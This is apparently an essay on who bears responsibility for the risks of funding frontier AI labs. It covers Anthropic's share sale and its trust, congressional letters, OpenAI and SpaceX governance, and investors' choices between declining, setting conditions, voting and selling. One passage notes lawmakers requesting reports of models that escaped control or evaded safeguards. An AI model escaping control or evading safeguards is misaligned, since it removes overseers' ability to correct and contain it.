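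The trustees in late October were the global health executive Neil Buddy Shah, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trust agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't check exactly what the trustees are allowed to do.

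It is also unclear who would decide whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says Anthropic's trust can stop company decisions. But Kevin Frazier, a law specialist at the University of Texas, said he didn't think he had seen any explicit rule that management must defer even to the board on such a release (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). The trust can replace directors who ignore it, but that may take longer than releasing a model.

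Anthropic argues that it exists largely to help the world get AI's benefits while avoiding its dangers, and that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." By this argument, protecting the founders from investors lets them put safety ahead of profit. There is some evidence that the founders will accept losses for a principle. In February the company refused to give the American military blanket permission to use its models for any lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic was still fighting that decision in court when it filed to sell shares.

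Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that a costly test like this would show what the company's commitment is worth. Refusing a customer is different from letting a rival get ahead, though, and Anthropic has said that it won't slow down alone. The founders of an ordinary listed company can say that shareholders would have replaced them if they had slowed down, but Anthropic's founders don't have that excuse because the company's structure prevents shareholders from replacing them.

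### The letters from Congress

On 27 October, the day after Anthropic filed its prospectus, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Dario Amodei. According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注*, she asked whether the company's safety controls matched its models' abilities and how selling shares would affect the risks. She also asked the company to explain its spending commitments and its dealings with the technology companies that invest in it, sell it computing power and buy its products. She asked how much of its revenue growth came from customers with no such ties, and gave Anthropic until 3 November to reply.

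The financial questions were about protecting investors as well as the public. Warren warned that the sale could leave "Americans holding the bag", according to Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO* (2026). Concern for small investors was reasonable, since a PitchBook analyst called their money "less sensitive to price" in Dina's *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail* (2026). But a senator can't delay a share sale by writing a letter, and no public evidence suggests that Warren's letter delayed this sale.

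Three House Democrats sent a separate letter to five companies on the same day. They asked for a list of incidents in which models had escaped control or evaded safeguards, and for notice of any new ones within 48 hours, or 24 if critical infrastructure was involved. That request is less relevant to the share sale but would be more useful for preventing a catastrophe. Other politicians were pushing in the opposite direction. *'Panic-inducing'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, had accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach". A company that hears both complaints has some reason to say less about its risks.

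### What each party to the sale owes

The table applies Young's criteria to the sale. The last column covers what each party should pay if Anthropic harms people who never agreed to the risk, whether or not the law would require that payment.

| Party | Main source of responsibility | What it should do now | What it should pay after an accident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | It builds and releases the models | Keep people able to check the models' safety work; name who can stop a release | The full damage, as far as its assets go |
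| Founders and directors | They make the decisions and have described the dangers | Slow down when they can't measure the risk; press for rules that bind rivals | Part of their own fortunes, if they were reckless |
| Trustees | They can replace most of the board | Fill empty seats; publish the trust agreement; hire safety experts | Nothing, unless they neglected the job |
| Suppliers that invest | Hardware the lab needs, and large gains | Ask about safety before supplying more | A share that reflects what they gained |
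| Underwriters | They organised the sale for a fee | Check that the warnings are accurate | Their fees, if they ignored signs of deception |
| Fund managers | Votes on behalf of many savers | Vote, and ask questions together | The fund's stake |
| Small buyers | A little money, given knowingly | Read the warnings; use their votes | Their stake |
| Congress | It can bind every American lab | Pass rules and give an agency the power to enforce them | What the others can't pay, from taxes |

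Anthropic has promised at least 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund, which Kahn says will give to charities and may directly support people AI has harmed, such as workers who lose their jobs. At the offering's valuation, 5% is about $75 billion, enough to pay 500,000 people $15,000 a year for ten years. But the fund is a gift, so displaced workers can't demand a share of it, and its value would collapse if an accident bankrupted the company.

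### How OpenAI and SpaceX compare

OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, and its formal controls are stronger in some ways. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove all its directors. Under an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. The foundation also appointed Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, as a director in September 2026. Anthropic should likewise name a body that can stop a release.

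In practice, Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, unless the committee steps in. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI's history is another reason for doubt. In November 2023 its board dismissed Altman, which it had clear legal power to do, but staff and investors forced his return four days later. A later review found that the board acted because of a breakdown in trust rather than a safety concern. Still, the episode showed that staff and investors can defeat the board without a formal vote, and they should answer for how they use that power.

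SpaceX has much weaker controls of this kind. Musk controls a majority of its votes, and no outside trust or foundation picks its directors. xAI started in 2023 as a public benefit corporation but had dropped that status by May 2024. Musk's control makes responsibility easier to assign, because he can't plausibly blame a board for decisions about Grok, but it also makes harm harder to prevent, since nobody inside the company can overrule him.

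Buyers of SpaceX shares are harder to judge than buyers of Anthropic's, because they may have wanted to invest in rockets and satellites and had to take the AI lab as well. Such buyers still supplied the lab with money, but with less intention of helping it than someone who bought shares in a company that only develops AI. Investors who back several labs at once can't easily use that excuse.

### What governments answer for

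The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) allowed Anthropic's share sale to go ahead on 18 November. Scherer (2026) had argued in *The SEC Should Block Anthropic's IPO to Protect the Public* that the company's spending commitments, most of which stretch into the 2030s, and its unaudited 2026 results would expose workers and retirees to losses. The SEC can stop a sale if the company's disclosures are misleading, but it has no power to reject a company for having dangerous products. Anthropic's registration statement carries the standard notice that the commission has neither approved nor disapproved of the shares. The SEC is therefore responsible for whether buyers got accurate information, while Congress is responsible for the lack of a federal agency charged with deciding whether the activity is safe enough to fund.

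Governments that merely permit the race can no longer plead ignorance of the danger, because the labs' leaders have repeatedly warned them about it. Some of those leaders have also asked for binding rules. Officials can still decide that the benefits are worth the risk, but they should say so publicly and explain why, so that voters can hold them to account.

Promoting the race adds to the government's responsibility. When the American government punished Anthropic for limiting military use of its models, it gave other labs a reason to avoid setting limits. A federal district court found in August that the government had retaliated unlawfully, although an appeals court upheld Anthropic's supply-chain designation in September. The administration's supporters can reasonably argue that elected officials, not a company, should decide how the military uses lawful technology, but their argument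 would be stronger if those officials had also made rules for the labs. In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, partly because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety.

The main federal attempt to check the race is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI in general), a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before the standards are set.

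If the labs are in a coordination game, good audits might be enough to make a voluntary accord work, as long as the labs learn one another's results. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, the accord needs penalties. The accord also leaves out the Chinese labs, which American officials cite as the reason for not slowing down.

The White House has also increased its own responsibility by taking charge of the problem. A swimmer who tells everyone else on a beach that he will save a drowning man has a greater duty to do so, because the others will then stay on the sand. If Congress or the states decide that the accord makes it unnecessary for them to act, the administration will be responsible for the loss of any protection they would otherwise have provided.

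The government would probably not have to defend itself in court. American judges generally won't hear claims over officials' policy judgments, but they may hear a claim that an official broke a specific rule. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court let a family sue over a polio vaccine that had infected their baby, because they alleged that officials had licensed it without the test data that the rules required. No comparable rule requires federal officials to see test data before a lab releases a model. If one of the six companies has no auditor on 1 January, the public will be able to complain but not to sue.

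## Choosing between declining, setting conditions, pressing from inside and selling

A funder has the most choice before it invests, when it can decline or set conditions. Afterwards, it can sell its stake or press the lab to change.

### Declining to provide new money

If enough investors stay out of a funding round, the lab raises less, waits longer or sells its shares more cheaply, and so buys fewer computers. The valuations OpenAI sought in autumn 2026 suggest the scale. A company raising $20 billion gives up about 1.43% of itself at a valuation of $1.4 trillion and 1.6% at $1.25 trillion. The difference costs the existing owners about $2 billion, which they would notice but which probably wouldn't change their plans.

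Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) argue in *The Impact of Impact Investing* that refusing to fund a profitable project seldom stops it, because other investors will step in. They think investors do more good by funding useful projects that would lose money, since nobody else will. An investor who turns down a lab could, for example, back a company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour and accept a poor return. Their argument is weaker when a young lab has few backers or only a few banks could arrange a loan.

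Investors who decline give up the return, which was enormous for people who turned down Anthropic's first round. Their refusal has failed if the round still closes on time at the price the lab wanted. They should also say what would change their minds because, as *Socially Responsible Divestment* points out, excluding a harmful company deprives it of capital but gives it no reason to reform.

### Setting conditions

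An early investor or a large lender can make its money conditional on safety measures. It might require the lab to let outside evaluators test each new model and publish their findings, to buy cover from an insurer that inspects the lab, to grant a board seat, or to hold back any model that fails agreed tests. A bank that lends to a data-centre developer can have the developer write such terms into the lab's lease.

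How much a funder can demand depends on how badly the lab needs that funder's money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab can sell $1 billion of shares to a careful investor, or sell the same shares to others for 5% less. The lab will accept conditions that cost it up to $50 million. It would agree to a $5 million evaluation but refuse a month's delay that cost $200 million. If other investors are offering the full price, the lab has no financial reason to accept either condition.

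Investors' conditions have changed a lab before. In 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, on terms that could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure its business by the end of the year. OpenAI finished restructuring that October. The condition had a deadline, put a large sum at stake and was easy for anyone to check, but it was meant to protect the investors rather than the public.

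Safety conditions have a weaker record. Open Philanthropy got a seat on OpenAI's board with its gift, but its representative left in 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders insisted on an ethics board and a ban on military use. Google never publicly named the board's members, and in 2025 it dropped its public promise not to build AI for weapons.

A promise to invest later may not persuade a lab to reform now. *Socially Responsible Divestment* models an investor who can't commit to future trades. If the investor cares a great deal about the harm, the company expects to be excluded even after it improves, so it doesn't reform. A contract can solve this by releasing the money in stages as the lab meets each condition.

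Even if a lab honors an investor's conditions, the investment can leave the public worse off because it helps the lab expand. If the conditions make each dollar of the lab's spending 20% less dangerous but the lab spends 30% more, the total danger rises by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04).

Voluntary standards could save each funder from inventing its own terms. In 2023 dozens of venture capital firms endorsed commitments drawn up by the nonprofit Responsible Innovation Labs, which ask start-ups to test their products and forecast the risks. Norway's sovereign wealth fund published its expectations the same year, including that company boards should take responsibility for AI. Both standards leave investors to decide when a lab is too dangerous to fund. Banks have a more concrete model in the Equator Principles, under which lenders to large projects make borrowers assess environmental and social harm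 and agree to a plan for limiting it. A similar standard for data centres could cover both the buildings and the models that run in them.

A condition has failed if the lab breaks it and still gets the next payment.

### Pressing from inside

Shareholders can vote, propose resolutions and talk to managers. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, use a model to show why voting could work surprisingly well. A company does harm worth h and could prevent it by spending d. Each shareholder gives other people's welfare a weight λ, which is 0 for someone completely selfish and 1 for someone who cares about strangers as much as themselves. In a simplified version, a shareholder who owns a fraction s of the company votes for prevention when

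λ(h − d) > sd.

In the earlier example, a lab could spend $15 billion to spare strangers $100 billion of expected harm, a net gain to society of $85 billion. A shareholder who would bear $100 of the cost should therefore vote yes if λ is more than about one in a billion. So the vote gives the right answer if most shareholders care about strangers even slightly, but achieves nothing if most care only about themselves.

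The model assumes that the vote is binding and that everyone knows the size of the harm. But most American shareholder proposals are only requests, and nobody knows how dangerous frontier AI is. Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta was already low in 2024, at 21.4% of the vote, and fell to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote.

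The table gives results for some of the best-supported proposals. The estimates in the last column come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) and *Meta AGM Results*, and the Microsoft figures come from the company's *2025 Final Proxy Voting Results*.

| Company | What the proposal wanted a report on | 2025 | 2026 | 2026 without insiders' extra-vote shares (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
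| Alphabet | Use of outside data to train AI | 12.3% | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet | Meeting climate goals despite AI's energy use | 8.2% | 7.3% | 22.6% |
| Meta | Use of outside data to train AI | 9.9% | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Amazon | Meeting climate goals despite AI's energy use | 20.1% | 18.4% | Not applicable |
| Microsoft | Use of outside data to train AI | 13.4% | No result yet | Not applicable |
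| Microsoft | Checks on human rights abuses by customers | 26.3% | No result yet | Not applicable |

Founders' voting control makes it almost impossible for a shareholder proposal they oppose to win a majority at Alphabet or Meta. Insiders hold Alphabet's Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and accounted for about 68% of the votes cast in 2026, so a proposal they all opposed could have received at most about 32%. A proposal to give every share one vote got 31.1%, or about 96% of the remaining votes if all the Class B shares opposed it. A similar proposal at Meta got 26.5%, or an estimated 85% excluding Mark Zuckerberg's shares.

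But founders' voting power doesn't fully explain the failures, because ordinary shareholders also voted down AI proposals at Amazon and Microsoft, where each share has one vote. The companies usually reply that they already publish enough, as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta did about AI's energy use (Insurance Journal, 2026). Shareholders may also dislike proposals that dictate how to run the board. A proposal to make Alphabet's audit committee responsible for overseeing AI won only 3.7% of the vote, although its supporters argued in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* that Microsoft, Cisco and others already assign AI oversight to a board committee.

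None of the shareholder proposals at Alphabet or Meta in 2026 specifically addressed losing control of a model. The training-data proposal came closest to addressing external costs in general, because it called for the companies to assess risks to "public welfare" as well as to their own finances.

A lawsuit probably did more than the audit committee proposal to make Alphabet create a risk and compliance committee in October 2025. Earlier that year, Alphabet had agreed to create a committee of that kind to settle a derivative suit over its antitrust problems, in which shareholders sued directors on the company's behalf. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* suggests that the proposal influenced the company before the vote, because Alphabet had already created the committee and cited it in reply.

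Private pressure may also achieve more than votes. Broccardo and colleagues cite studies in which responsible funds improved companies' behaviour through private talks, and one in which companies cut toxic emissions after environmental activists filed proposals. They were also encouraged that 20% of environmental and social proposals passed in the first half of 2021, but no environmental proposal won a majority in 2025 or 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

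Shareholders may soon find it harder to get a proposal onto the ballot. The Securities and Exchange Commission's staff used to tell companies, on request, whether they could leave a proposal out, but they stopped answering most of these requests in November 2025 and all of them in August 2026, as Haynes Boone's *SEC Ends Shareholder Proposal No-Action Reviews* (2026) explains. Four of the twelve proposals Amazon tried to exclude in 2025 still reached a vote, but none of the seven it tried to exclude in 2026 did.

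The commission proposed on 16 September to abolish Rule 14a-8, which makes companies include shareholder proposals in their proxy materials. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, thinks the rule exceeds the commission's authority and intrudes on state law, according to Ballotpedia. McRitchie (2026), in *Lobby Day*, objects that the commission counted savings of $39.6 million a year for companies but put no dollar value on any benefit to investors. A final decision could come before the 2027 meetings. Microsoft has promised to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 whatever the commission decides, according to Holloway (2026) in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*. Texas, where SpaceX moved its legal home in 2024, already lets companies restrict who can file proposals or derivative suits, according to Alliance Advisors' *2026 U.S. Post Season Report* (2026).

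Pressing takes little besides staff time, and anyone with voting shares can take part, but a large fund will get meetings that a small saver won't. Pressing has failed if support stays flat for several years and the company changes nothing. Shareholders who can't outvote a lab's founders may do better at Microsoft and Amazon, where no founder has a majority of the votes. Both companies fund frontier labs and supply them with computers, so their shareholders could ask what safety conditions the companies attach. The number of investors willing to press Microsoft seems to be holding up. According to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), the 56 who filed this year's human rights proposal own more than $300 million of shares, almost four times what last year's filers held. The proposal covers misuse of Microsoft's AI, and shareholders vote on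 it on 8 December.

### Selling

Selling existing shares takes no cash away from the lab, so it can influence the lab only through the share price, the new owners or public opinion.

The effect through the share price is tiny. Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that when American investors avoid harmful companies, those companies' cost of capital rises by 0.44 basis points (0.0044 percentage points). For a lab that raised $100 billion, that would be $4.4 million a year. The estimate assumes that socially conscious investors hold less than 2% of the market's wealth. A trade group for ethical investing puts their share far higher, but even with its figure the effect is only 8 basis points, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*. That would be $80 million a year for the same lab. Berk and van Binsbergen think the effect would become significant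 only if investors with over 80% of the market avoided these companies.

Selling may make the lab behave worse, because people who sell for ethical reasons usually care more about its conduct than the buyers do. Executives might not mind a divestment campaign. *The Unintended Consequences of Divestment* points out that a low share price followed by high returns makes their grants of shares and options more valuable.

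Selling has its best record in changing public opinion. Kemp, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *Financing Our Final Hour*, argue that most divestment campaigns aim to turn companies into pariahs so that governments will regulate them. Campaigns against investing in landmines and cluster munitions, for example, were closely involved in the political efforts that led to treaties banning those weapons. Student protests in the 1980s helped push IBM, Ford and General Motors out of South Africa. However, a 1999 study cited by Broccardo and colleagues found the campaign had no effect on South African companies' share prices. Broccardo and colleagues think selling attracts more attention than voting, because each famous institution that joins a campaign makes news, while a shareholder vote makes news at most twice.

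In their model, a determined minority can sometimes achieve more by selling than by voting when most investors are selfish. But selfish investors buy some of the shares that others sell, which weakens the effect. Nobody sells, and the company doesn't change, unless the most committed investors are willing to bear most of the clean-up cost. Selling can also force a company to spend more on preventing harm than the harm would cost. Voting avoids this overspending in the model because shareholders compare the cost of prevention with the cost of the harm.

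#### Cahn's puzzle

The philosopher Steven Cahn argued in 1987 that people who think it is wrong to own a company's shares can't consistently sell them. Gordon and Sadowsky (1989), in *Morally Principled Divestiture?*, set out the argument roughly like this:

1. It is wrong to own the company's shares.
2. It is wrong to entangle someone else in a wrong.
3. Nobody can sell a share unless somebody buys it.
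4. So the seller entangles the buyer in a wrong.
5. So it is wrong to sell the shares.

Cahn (2024), in *On Divestiture*, compares the seller to a family that gets rid of a dangerous toy by selling it to another family.

The philosopher Daniel Cohen replied that selling is a way to put pressure on wrongdoers, as in the campaign against apartheid. Gordon and Sadowsky answer that a good aim doesn't excuse every means, so someone who accepts the first two steps still has a problem. Another philosopher, Kerry Walters, compared selling to resigning from an immoral job, which people may do even though the employer will hire a replacement. Gordon and Sadowsky object that the employer decides independently to hire the replacement, while the seller directly makes someone else an owner. They suggest that a shareholder might instead give up the shares without selling them, though the remaining owners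 would then each own slightly more of the company.

The first step is the weakest. *The Ethics of Shareholding* makes an exception for buyers who can and will stop the misbehaviour, so selling to one of them wouldn't pass on any wrong. Sellers on a stock exchange can't choose their buyers, but most of those buyers contribute almost nothing to what the company does. The toy is also a poor comparison, because it endangers the family that buys it, while replacing one small shareholder with another doesn't make a lab more dangerous to the public. The puzzle matters more for a big investor whose votes could restrain the lab, because selling to someone indifferent gives up that influence.

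### Buying a harmful company to improve it

It may be right for an investor to buy a company because it does harm, if owning it lets them reform it. *Social Responsibility, Consequentialism and Public Policy* (Moisson, 2024) works out when this holds for an investor who cares only about the actual effect of their own choice. The model has a clean technology and a dirty one, and an investor who buys dirty plants can clean them at some cost.

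Suppose a region has so many old coal plants that they sell for less than a new one would cost to build. The old plants will run no matter who owns them, so buying one adds no pollution, and fitting it with filters removes some. But if developers are still building plants, buying one helps push up prices, and somebody builds another. In that case, it is better to invest in clean technology.

Frontier AI is much more like the second case, because labs and their suppliers are still expanding very quickly. Investors in the model can also decide how to run whatever they own, which hardly any shareholder in a lab can do. There might be a good case for buying a majority of the votes in a lab that had stopped growing, but not for buying 1% of Anthropic.

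Moisson considers two other moral standards under which investing in the clean technology is always right. One holds investors responsible for the average harm of the technology they fund, and the other for what would happen if everybody acted as they did. An investor who accepts either standard can't defend owning a dangerous lab by promising to improve it.

### Funds that own the whole economy

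Large pension funds often hold shares in almost every big company, so they pay for one company's external costs through their other investments. Kemp and colleagues call such investors "universal owners" and argue that letting their companies contribute to global catastrophes is self-defeating. They also point out that no choice of shares can protect a fund from a danger to the whole planet. A fund could sell all its AI shares and still lose its other investments in a catastrophe.

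Broccardo and colleagues don't rely on this argument because it leaves out harm to anyone except investors. Suppose racing adds $50 billion to the value of the labs, costs other companies $30 billion, and costs people outside the stock market $100 billion. A fund that owns 1% of every company gains $200 million from the race, while society as a whole loses $80 billion. In the extreme case of extinction, the fund's calculation would include the loss of its investments, but not the deaths of its members or anybody else.

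Fund managers also have little to gain from acting. If a manager charges 0.05% a year and a campaign makes its clients' shares worth $100 million more, the manager earns an extra $50,000 a year, which may not cover the cost of the campaign. Competing managers whose clients own the same shares benefit without doing anything. The universal ownership argument therefore applies more strongly to pension trustees, who act for savers, than to the fund managers they hire. It is strongest for harms that fall mainly on other businesses, such as cyber attacks and financial crises.

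### A decision for a pension fund

Suppose a $100 billion teachers' pension fund has three AI investments to consider (all figures here are invented). Its index holdings include $1.2 billion of Lab A, whose founders hold most of the votes. It also owns $5 billion of Microsoft and Amazon. Lab B, a private company that plans to spend $20 billion this year, has offered the fund $500 million of new shares. The trustees think both labs are taking risks they have no right to impose.

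Lab B comes first, because the fund has the most influence before it pays. If other investors would replace 60% of the fund's money, investing would add $200 million, or 1%, to Lab B's budget. If the danger rises in line with spending, conditions that made the lab more than about 1% safer would do more good than refusing. The fund should therefore ask for outside evaluators who can publish their findings, and pay the second half of the money only after those evaluators have had proper access.

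A fund whose money is easy to replace achieves little by declining to invest, so even modest conditions would be worth having, but it is in a poor position to get them, and Lab B may reject them. If it does, the trustees should decline. If Lab B's shares would have returned 12% a year and the fund can get 8% elsewhere, declining costs $20 million a year, or $20 for each $100,000 of pension savings. The trustees could reasonably tell members that this is a fair price for not helping to endanger them.

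The trustees can do less that is useful with the $1.2 billion in Lab A, because the founders can outvote the fund and selling would barely affect the lab's cost of capital. Selling would also make the fund's results differ from the market's. The fund would miss a $1.2 billion gain if Lab A's shares doubled after the sale, or avoid a $600 million loss if they halved. The trustees should keep the shares for now, vote them, and put most of their effort into pressing Microsoft and Amazon. The fund owns well under 1% of either company, so the trustees need to work with other funds.

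They should also set a deadline, or "pressing from inside" can become an excuse for doing nothing. If after two years neither supplier has disclosed any safety conditions and Lab A is still lobbying against binding rules, the fund should join other funds in publicly selling its Lab A shares and calling for specific legislation. The sale still wouldn't deprive the lab of money, but lawmakers would find it hard to ignore thirty pension funds announcing it on the same day.

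### A decision for a small saver

A teacher has $50,000 in an index fund, including $1,000 of shares in AI labs. The teacher can't negotiate with a lab, and selling $1,000 of shares wouldn't noticeably affect one. The most useful thing the teacher can do is influence how the fund manager votes the shares. BlackRock, the world's largest fund manager, has begun to let some investors choose how it votes theirs. If the teacher's fund offers that choice, the teacher can choose a voting policy that supports proposals on AI risk for free.

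Otherwise the teacher could move to a fund with a better voting record. Broccardo and colleagues think this is more effective than selling individual shares, because it moves assets, and the votes that go with them, from one manager to another. If the new fund charged 0.1% more, the move would cost $50 a year and shift the votes on all $50,000, not only on the $1,000 in labs.

A fund that excluded every company heavily involved in AI would be a worse choice for most people. It would leave out several of the largest companies in the market, which would make the teacher's retirement less predictable. If it also charged 0.3% more, the teacher would pay an extra $150 a year. Giving that $150 to an organisation that researches AI safety or campaigns for better rules would probably do more good. Kolers would still object to staying invested without pressing for change, but choosing how the fund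 votes partly meets that objection.

The decision is simpler if a broker offers the teacher new shares in a lab's public offering. Most of the teacher's money would go to the lab, the teacher would get almost no say in how the lab is run, and an ordinary index fund is an easy alternative. A teacher who thinks the lab is wronging the public should turn the shares down, even though somebody else will probably buy them.
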